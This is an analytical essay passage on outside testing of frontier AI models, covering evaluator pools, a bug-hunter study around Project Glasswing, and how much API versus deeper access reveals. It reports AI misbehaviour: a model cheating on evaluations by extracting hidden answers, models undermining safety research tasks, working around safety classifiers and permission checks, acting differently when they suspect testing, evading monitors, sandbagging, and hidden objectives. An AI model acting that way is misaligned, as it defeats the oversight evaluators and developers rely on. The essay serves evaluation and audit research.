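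That is a serious problem for the optimistic view of crowds, but the comparison is crude. Browser flaws vary widely in how hard they are to find, and Chromium's developers fixed flaws in stable releases after 81 days on average, which limited the time for a second discovery. The deep team's 50% is also invented, and a real team might fall equally far short of it. If hardly anyone can find a flaw, an attacker is also less likely to find it before the developer fixes it.

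Timing also weakens the case for relying on a crowd to find flaws before release, because most of the crowd arrives after ordinary users have the product, when a dangerous flaw can already do harm. Over the years that Atefi and colleagues studied, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in Chromium's stable releases, but only 198 reported them in development releases, which few people other than testers use. For Firefox the figures were 413 and 285.

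Evaluators may not stay long either. In the HackerOne programmes, discoveries peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, the tenth week brings about 40% as many discoveries as the first. New programmes also drew researchers away from existing ones. If AI testers behave similarly, each new model will draw attention away from the last. Some testers may be more likely to stay with one model. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017) found that some contributors worked on a specific project while others did not, and that the two groups had different motives.

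### Blind spots and skill in AI red-teaming

AI testers acquire blind spots partly by reusing each other's work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, found that people who reuse an existing dataset of attacks often inherit its definition of harm. One practitioner fixed 22 categories of risk before starting, which makes a test systematic but also makes it easy to miss a danger that fits none of them. Forty teams that build on the same dataset are therefore closer to one team than to forty independent ones in the variety of harms they look for.

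Evaluators' backgrounds also affect what they find, at least for social harms. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites a study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than other participants did. In *PluriHarms* (2026), political differences between raters were larger among people with more experience of online abuse. A panel of similar people could all agree and still overlook what others would find harmful.

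When a danger is technical, a variety of evaluators is a poor substitute for expertise. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators' harm ratings of the same dangerous content shifted by 100 points when only the wording changed. Such annotators could report offensive answers reliably enough, but they may not know whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, so a thousand of them might contribute less to a biological weapons test than one virologist.

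Safeguards can also make skilled testers ineffective. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that refusals and switches to Opus 4.8 kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable 5 during its first release. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the switching rate was 100%. Anyone could use Fable 5, so the pool of potential evaluators looked very large, but those who ran this test were mostly measuring Opus 4.8.

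This evidence favours using a large and varied pool of evaluators to find bias, offensive content and easily triggered failures, which many kinds of people can recognise. For biological weapons and advanced hacking, the individual evaluator's skill and access probably matter more than the size and variety of the pool. Even in these areas, a few experts with different methods should do better than the same number who all use similar methods.

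### The costs of a large pool

Someone has to read the reports that a crowd submits, including the duplicates. About 15% of the valid Chromium reports and 21% of the valid Firefox reports were duplicates. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) gives a range of 30–40% for bug bounties generally, and notes that researchers may spend weeks on a bug only for someone else to collect the reward. Developers can at least learn from duplicates which flaws are easy to find.

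Invalid reports have no such benefit. Google's bounty programmes paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023, but *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that most reports did not lead to any product bug. Sorting the useful reports from the rest, known as triage, is harder for AI companies because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Staff may need to run a reported attack repeatedly to see whether it works.

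More evaluators also create more chances for a leak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each evaluator has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking something through carelessness or theft. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1.5% for three evaluators and 63% for 200.

The crowd is more likely to leak, but the two groups would leak different things. An API user has no weights or internal reports to reveal, and can mostly give away jailbreaks that other users might find anyway. An evaluator with deep access might expose much more. The crowd's 63% risk is about 42 times the small team's 1.5%, so the small team is more dangerous if its leak would do more than 42 times as much damage. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, similarly matches kinds of access to kinds of risk in a matrix developed with the help of 39 experts.

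The Future of Life Institute's index records that both Anthropic's private bounty programme and OpenAI's biological bounty for GPT-5.5 made participants sign non-disclosure agreements. These agreements may keep a jailbreak from spreading, but they also stop other testers from learning about it and checking it.

A small, professional pool of evaluators can also have accidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left test machines connected to the internet. The incident rate was low, but Irregular works for several developers, so a mistake in its usual set-up could affect more than one of them.

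### When a small pool has no backup

When only one or two evaluators can test a model, losing one can leave a question unanswered, whereas losing one of 200 barely changes the chance of finding a flaw. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but the AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. Transformer objected that this left the public relying on OpenAI's word.

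*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, highlights the British institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published the result in its system card, though Simula complains that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The institute did not take part in the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, so the team that had found the problem could not check whether the new version still had it.

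## What outside bug hunters did when large vendors got Claude Mythos

Evaluators who lose access to a model may test something else or stop testing. The closest evidence on which is more likely comes from people who hunt for flaws in ordinary software. When Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large American firms in April 2026, independent bug hunters had to compete without it against those firms' security teams. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, used public records to track what the bug hunters did next.

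### How Mosk tracked the bug hunters

Most published software flaws get an identifier in an international list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Each record gives the date and the affected products, but fewer than half name the finder. Mosk added credits from vendors' security notices, bounty programmes and open-source projects, which raised the share of flaws with a named finder to 73%. The data cover about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Two catalogues show which flaws attackers are known to have used.

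Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from its models, so none of them could join later and distort the comparison. A second comparison used 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel, but it stops at the end of May because some of them may have joined in June. Both comparisons measure how much more one group's disclosures changed than the other's over the same months. Both rely on the assumption that, without Glasswing, the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same percentage rate.

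No outside bug hunter had Mythos, so Mosk couldn't compare those who got it with those who didn't. Instead, the study compares them by how much they had depended on Glasswing firms' code. For each of the 7,237 outside people and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, Mosk calculated the share of that year's finds that were in Glasswing firms' code. The average was 14%, but for 981 of them it was more than half. Mosk then tracked everyone's monthly credits from January 2025 to September 2026, counting months without credits as zero so that quitting would show up in the data.

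Measuring dependence a year before the launch is a sensible precaution. A bug hunter selected for an unusually good run of Microsoft bugs will probably find fewer afterwards whatever Anthropic does, and the year's gap gives most of that decline time to happen before the launch.

In simplified form, the model is

expected flaws in a month = exp(*a* + *m* + *β* × *s* × *after*).

Here *a* accounts for the researcher's usual rate, and *m* accounts for whatever affected all researchers that month. The variable *s* is the share of the researcher's 2024 finds that were in Glasswing code, and *after* is 1 from April 2026 and 0 before. Mosk adds a similar term for the June expansion. For someone whose 2024 finds were all in Glasswing code, *s* is 1, so the launch multiplies their expected finds by *e*^*β*.

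### Moving without quitting

For flaws in Glasswing firms' code, *β* was −0.832. Compared with a researcher with no history of work on that code, one who had worked only on it reported 57% fewer flaws there (*e*^−0.832 ≈ 0.43) and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. The confidence intervals below are calculated from Mosk's standard errors.

| Outcome for a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing code | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
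|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in Glasswing firms' code | 57% fewer | 7% to 80% fewer |
| Flaws found in other non-Chinese firms' code | 2.4 times as many | 1.1 to 5.3 times |
| All flaws found | 1.6 times as many | 0.95 to 2.8 times |
| Share of months with no credit | Up 0.3 percentage points | Down 1.3 to up 1.9 points |

Mosk concludes that the bug hunters stayed in the market but moved to code whose vendors did not have the model. The evidence that they stayed is weaker than the evidence that they moved. Before the launch, the 981 specialists had a credit in only about 7% of months, and the interval includes a fall to below 5%. Six months is also a short time to detect whether someone has given up work that produces a result only every year or so.

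The effect is also small in absolute terms. It amounts to about one fewer flaw in Glasswing code every two years for each of the 981 specialists, or roughly 41 fewer a month for the whole group, which is about three per Glasswing firm. Over the same period, outside reports to the average Glasswing firm rose from about 18 a month to 54.

The Glasswing firms ended up with three times as many outside reports as before, so the 57% doesn't mean that outsiders abandoned them. Most of the increase came from people with no credits in 2024, but the number of flaws with at least one finder from the 2024 group also roughly doubled. This is possible because the 57% compares specialists with other researchers, some of whom were starting to look at Glasswing code. One plausible reason for the newcomers is that public AI models had made bug hunting easier to take up. If so, the pool of outsiders grew while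 they had no access to the best tool.

### What the Glasswing firms found

Disclosures by the firms with Mythos rose about 120% relative to those of Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws per firm per month. High-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times the earlier level. The flaws that firms credited to their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32, the most direct sign that the model helped. Vendors took no longer than before to fix the flaws that outsiders reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors.

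The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, from its earlier level of 1.4%. Mosk finds that the number of exploited flaws did not change compared with the large non-Chinese firms, so the share seems to have fallen mainly because the firms published more flaws. For example, if attackers use 14 of a vendor's 1,000 flaws, and the vendor then publishes another 1,000 that nobody attacks, the share halves but customers suffer just as many attacks. The extra publications don't seem to have given attackers many new targets, although the data can rule out only a doubling of attacks, not a smaller rise.

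Anthropic's own figures are much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from its scans of open-source software through October. The company said more than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity, based on a survey of only some members, and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

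Anthropic engaged six outside security firms to check some of the flaws its models reported in open-source software. The firms were asked to reproduce each flaw, decide whether it was real and rate its severity. By 22 May, the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows a total of 6,376 reviewed findings as of 2 November, covering all severities and several Claude models. The firms confirmed 6,009 of these, or 94.2%.

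That 94% rate is impressive, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "true positive" broadly, including bugs already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The six firms had also reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, prioritizing the serious ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Patches take time, and Anthropic says some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

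In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws on behalf of the security company VulnCheck. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt the true-positive rate. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many of its reported flaws duplicated others on its list. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained more broadly that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

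The validation work also shows how a restricted release can create jobs for outsiders. Human review had become the slow part, so Anthropic needed outside reviewers to check its findings, although it chose the reviewers itself.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms because their software was important, so they differ from other firms in ways that could affect the results. Mosk found no sign that the Glasswing firms were already diverging from other firms in the months before they got Mythos. A test with a pretend launch in April 2025 also showed no effect.

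Other factors may also have contributed to the increase. In 2026, OpenAI started its own effort to secure important software, and Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious flaws published by notable organisations in July, five times the record before Mythos. Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's public models either, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out two months before Glasswing began. When Mosk allows for a separate effect starting in February, when Opus 4.6 came out, the increase attributed to Mythos drops from about 120% to 63%.

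The Chinese comparison has its own problems. The 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name each published an average of five flaws a month before the launch, compared with 29 for each Glasswing firm. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what they can share abroad. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened disclosure after April, and Chinese firms published more of their own flaws. But relative to the 26 large firms from other countries, the Glasswing firms' increase was only about 40%. That comparison covers only April and May, before most of the rise, so it probably understates the effect.

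The finding about attacks is the weakest. Over the main study period, the data contain only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also appears later, a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks on the comparison group. Mosk calls the two-thirds fall "suggestive rather than established", which seems right.

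Timing and credit are bigger concerns for the findings about bug hunters. Vendors often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, so many of the credits from April to June must be for work done before the launch. The specialists' results in Glasswing code had also been gradually declining during 2025, and Mosk accepts that part of the 57% may be a continuation of that decline.

Credits also don't measure how much bug hunters searched. Someone who finds a flaw that the vendor's team found last week may get nothing, and would look in the data like someone who had stopped searching. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is shortening its deadlines from 2027 because AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Vendors were also changing their bounty programmes. *GitHub restructures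 bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that Microsoft's GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme in July after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports. That change could send bug hunters elsewhere even if Microsoft had never had Mythos.

Disclosures undercount vendors' discoveries for a similar reason. Glasswing members said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all severities. The study therefore probably understates how many flaws the model found. I trust its main result for bug hunters, that some specialists shifted toward other firms' code, more than its estimate of the size of that shift.

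### Losing a tool and losing the thing to test

Bug hunters without Mythos could still test Windows or Chrome, because a model is only a tool for their work. Safety evaluators study the model itself, which they can't do without access to it. Mosk's 57% therefore can't be used to estimate how many safety evaluators a restricted release would displace.

Bug hunters and safety evaluators also have different reasons for leaving. The bug hunters were competing with better-equipped insiders to find each flaw first. A second safety test is useful even when it agrees with the first, because people then don't have to take the developer's word for the result. Competition from insiders should therefore discourage evaluators less than it does bug hunters, but evaluators still need to be able to run a model to test it.

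Bug hunters could also look for bugs in many other companies' software. On average, 83% of their 2024 finds were already in the code of non-Chinese firms outside Glasswing. There are far fewer frontier models than software products, and evaluators who can't get access to one have three main substitutes: a public version with safeguards, an older model, or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

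A public version can be very close to the restricted one, as Fable 5.2 is to Mythos 5.2, but its safeguards interfere with the tests that matter most. The Hacker News reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a hacking test. Without special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

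A slightly older model can be a poor substitute for a newer one. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average. Mosk notes that Mythos Preview, announced two months later, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. An evaluator who had tested only Opus 4.6 could have correctly reported that it could not take over the network, but that report would have been a poor guide to what Mythos Preview could do.

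Open-weight models solve the access problem completely, because evaluators get white-box access without asking anyone and can keep the same version for as long as an experiment needs. The drawback is that they are behind. The British institute found that the strongest Chinese models of mid-2026, DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed on hacking tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn flaws into working attacks, the American government's CAISI gave these scores:

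| Model | Who could use it in mid-2026 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing members | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, with the weights | 21.4 |

The gap may be smaller on other tests, since Epoch AI notes that some people rate GPT-5.5 as equal to Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. But any lag of several months is a problem. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, by which time Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1 and then 5.2.

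Tests on a weak model are better evidence of what a stronger model can do than of what it can't. If a weak model can give working instructions for something dangerous, a stronger general-purpose model probably can too once its safeguards are off. But the stronger model may also succeed where the weak one fails, as the network attack shows. This is a problem for developers, who usually want a test before release to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

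Findings about behaviour are harder to carry over in either direction, because they depend on how each developer trained its model. For example, tests of older versions could not have revealed Mythos 5's greater tendency to compromise safety research. Findings about safeguards are also harder to carry over. If a jailbreak works on GLM-5.2, an evaluator can try it on Mythos, but that success is little evidence of whether Anthropic's classifiers would catch it.

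Of the work evaluators do on open-weight models, the methods carry over best to restricted ones. A team can build a test on an open-weight model, find the mistakes in the test's scoring, learn how to get the model's best performance, and be ready if a developer later offers a week with a restricted model. Open-weight models are therefore good for keeping evaluators in practice, though someone still has to pay for the work.

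Evaluators who move to open-weight models may also do some good, just as the displaced bug hunters found flaws in code that Mythos had not been used on. More evaluators would help people who use DeepSeek's and Z.ai's flagship models, which had no named outside testers before release, but would not improve the testing of restricted models.

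## What can be tested through an API, and what deeper access adds

Most outsiders who test a closed model have only an API. It shows them how the model responds to a prompt but hides much of what produced the response, and they can badly misjudge the model if they forget this.

### Safeguards that hide abilities

In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered any prompt that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. In the API, Anthropic made refusal the default but let testers opt in to an answer from Opus. Testers could therefore count refusals as failures, which makes Fable 5 look less capable than it is, or accept Opus's answers, which combines the performance of two models in one result.

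Opus's help barely changed Fable 5's overall score but greatly raised some of its science scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable an overall score of 75.14% with Opus's help and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing that help lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Vals AI also found that Fable refused nearly every question about biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable first with a score of 64.9, but Opus had answered about 8% of the tasks.

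Anyone relying on the public API would have had little idea how much biology the model knew. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the version without the biology safeguards, by pairing six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with AI experts. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than every specialist team, which Anthropic called its strongest single sign that the model might help to develop novel weapons.

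Testing a model without its safeguards shows what an attacker would gain by defeating them or stealing the weights. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* correctly objects that the resulting score describes a model the public can't use.

OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, and a version that showed its unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Even with this access, METR couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

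| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Removing the safeguards had solved only one of METR's problems, and it considered none of these measurements robust. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this judgment on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

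According to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, Apollo could use Fable only with the model's AI-research classifiers turned on. By 1 September, METR had tested the successor, Mythos 5.1, on AI research tasks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones, so it is unclear what METR's version would have refused. It is also unclear whether Apollo has gained similar access.

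### Changes that testers can't see

A tester who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong, but for its first two days Fable 5 had a safeguard that gave no sign of acting. According to the original system card, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), Fable would become less effective at developing frontier language models, and users would not be told when this happened. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal signals, and light further training.

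Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it might have affected nearly all the requests from a team measuring how well Fable could build AI systems. The team could have concluded that the model was mediocre at this work, because nothing in the output would have suggested otherwise.

The essay also gives the best argument for secrecy. Some automated attacks try thousands of prompts and keep the ones that get past a classifier, so an attacker can use visible refusals to decide which attempts to discard. If the model just does slightly worse work instead, the attacker has much less to go on, but unfortunately the evaluator does too.

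After complaints from across the AI field, Anthropic made the safeguard visible by 11 June and had an Opus model answer the flagged requests instead. A team that ran the same test on 9 and 12 June could have tested two systems under one name. Fable returned in July with another new classifier. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have stable access to a fixed version, so that others can repeat a test and developers can't select only the best runs. Given the changes to Fable, that fixed version should probably include the safeguards as well as the weights.

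### Rate limits, cost and settings

Rare behaviour takes many trials to find. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. If the true rate were one in 10,000, an outsider would need about 30,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05).

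If each trial used 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, it would cost $1.60 at Mythos 5.2's list price, and the whole test of 30,000 trials would cost $48,000. With a limit of 1,000 trials a day, the test would take a month. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits can prevent statistically significant results. Money is less of a problem for METR. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it tokens.

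Seeing word probabilities can lower the cost of testing when the behaviour is a single word. It helps much less with a long task in which the model makes hundreds of choices, because a small probability at one step is of little use in predicting where the whole sequence would lead.

Testers can also underestimate a model by using the wrong settings or having too little time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a short testing window left time to run only one of two reasoning settings on ARC Prize's newest test. When ARC Prize first tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it did not use some general API settings that might have raised the score. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as fair and in effect conceded that the original test had disadvantaged OpenAI.

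OpenAI wanted a higher score, so it had good reason to point this out. A developer has much less reason to correct a test that underestimates its model's ability to make weapons. Errors in safety tests are therefore less likely to become known when they make a model look safe.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers can hide that text or show only a summary. Charnock and colleagues point out that unedited reasoning helps a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. It can also show whether the model has identified the task as a possible test.

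Suspecting that it is being evaluated can change a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A customer using an ordinary API can't make these edits.

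Even a model's full reasoning can leave out whether it recognised that it was being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so, and reading more of its reasoning wouldn't show which.

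Looking inside a model might reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Anthropic used internal signals to estimate how often Mythos Preview did this, and found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model mentioned it. When Anthropic suppressed the signals linked to this awareness, some kinds of bad behaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same tools whenever a developer uses them in its own tests. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this, but the experiments it cites are good reasons to agree.

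In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien also calls for standard outside access and for model reasoning that humans can still read. METR found GPT-5.6's obvious cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would notice worse behaviour too. If later models seem better behaved, they may have improved or they may have learned to evade the monitors. METR says evaluators can't tell which from a normal pre-release test without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

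### No further training

Further training can reveal abilities that a model refuses to use. It can also help catch a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. If training on a few hundred examples of a task done well greatly improves the model's performance, the model probably had most of the ability already.

A version without safety training is a useful but imperfect substitute. Anthropic used one for many of its biology tests of Mythos 5 and found that even this version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

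Unless they train the model further, testers may mistake what it did in their test for the most it can do. Charnock and colleagues think training access matters especially for models that customers can train, as they could with GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. A customer's training may give the model abilities that the tester never saw.

### Showing the developer the questions

Testing through an API also sends every test question to the developer. ARC Prize requires the developers it works with to agree not to keep its private questions. Anthropic kept Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its private test on the model at launch.

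If test questions get into training data, even by accident, later models may score well because they have seen them. Tests of dangerous abilities could also understate those abilities, because a developer could train a model to refuse the test questions but not closely related ones. A double-blind evaluation addresses both problems by hiding the questions from the developer.

Developers can prepare for a familiar type of test even when the questions are secret. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a task that involved training a small language model quickly. METR was impressed but thought the models' training might have been optimised for similar tasks.

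### What one more layer is worth

Deeper access helps more with some tests than with others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the difference in three simulated audits. In each, a small neural network acted as the auditor and learned to judge another model from examples with known answers. The researchers varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it got, and the auditor's size (a proxy for computing power). They ran each combination 64 times.

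The first level of access gave only the model's final answer. The next added a raw score or word probabilities, and later levels added the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. A model processes its input through a series of these layers, each producing numbers that feed the next.

The first audit estimated how differently a model treated two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and asked the auditor to estimate the gap in each one's average predictions:

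gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was reasonably large, and a larger auditor cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to calculate two averages.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers scored the auditor by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the auditor finds a randomly chosen fake response more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

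Auditors who saw only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains the best evidence of what the input was. Fable's silent safeguards could have caused a similar problem, since one of the listed methods was changing the user's prompt. But the simulated models had only five inputs, so we can infer little about Claude from the exact gains.

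The third audit used real language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether simple statements were true, and was sometimes instructed to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The auditor saw the question and reply but not the instructions.

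The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the AUROC scores. It assumes that the suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width.

| What the auditor had | AUROC | Lies caught if 1% of honest replies cause false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, no hidden layers | About 0.73 | 7% |
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 | 37% |
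| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 | 72% |
| The most transcripts and all the layers tested, but unfamiliar kinds of lie | 0.67 | 4% |

Access to a single hidden layer helped a lie detector slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Combining the layer with the extra transcripts was much better than either alone, but each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, using an auditor 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A developer that refuses to reveal a whole model could therefore still help a lie detector a great deal by revealing the layer nearest the output.

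These averages combine results that differ widely between models. From the text alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. For Mistral's model, extra transcripts could make up for missing layers, and deeper layers kept helping. A rule based on one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

The fall to 0.67 is a bigger problem for anyone using such a detector. The unfamiliar lies included a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question, or choosing a different answer under pressure. For the second kind, scores on the Llama and Mistral models fell to about chance. More transcripts often made detection of unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and deeper access sometimes made it worse too, perhaps because the auditor had learned the signs of one kind of lie too closely. Evaluators don't know in advance how a new model might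 lie, so the 0.98 is a best case.

### The hidden-objective game and the black-box argument

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams try to discover it. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data was enough to find the objective, while the team with only API access failed. The task was closer to what safety evaluators do than looking for one known type of lie, because the teams did not know what they were looking for.

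The result shows that deep access can be enough, but not which part of that access mattered. Those who succeeded had both the weights and the training data, and an unusual set of training documents could reveal the objective without any study of the model's internals. One team's failure is also weak evidence that API testing can't work, because a different team might have asked the right question.

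The game supported Casper and colleagues' argument from the year before that black-box access was not enough for rigorous audits. One of their reasons was that black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

Results since then support a narrower version of the argument. An auditor who wants to measure average differences in output should pay for more queries before asking for access to hidden layers. For known kinds of lie, some models' text contains many clues. Goyal and colleagues also cite work in which detectors that read a model's internals did only slightly better than black-box ones. But the audit of falsified responses strongly supports the original view, because no number of predictions could replace inspecting the model's internals. Evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test has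 strengthened that view further.

Researchers disagree about how far more data can make up for less access to a model. Goyal and colleagues think developers and auditors could negotiate such a trade in some audits. Charnock and colleagues say that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes, since even the full training data would not make some backdoors easy to find through an API. Both can be right, because the trade is possible only if the model's outputs contain some evidence of what the auditor is looking for.

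### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turn these distinctions into three access levels, which they relate to the standards in the European Union's code of practice.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; versions from different stages of training; a version without safety training; unedited reasoning; filters that testers can turn off | Further training on the tester's data; word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | Full access to internal signals, including gradients; custom training objectives; direct tests of the filters |
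| Information | Hidden instructions, outline of training data, list of safeguards and how well they work, brief statements about internal results | Detailed test methods, tools and settings | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, the filters' thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Very large jumps, or when release depends on the results |

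Even the lowest access level, AL1, is far better than a public API. Customers of Fable 5.2 can't use a version without safety training or turn off the filters, so even a million of them together would not have AL1 access. "API-only" can therefore describe evaluators with very different access, and the difference matters most when testing for dangerous abilities.

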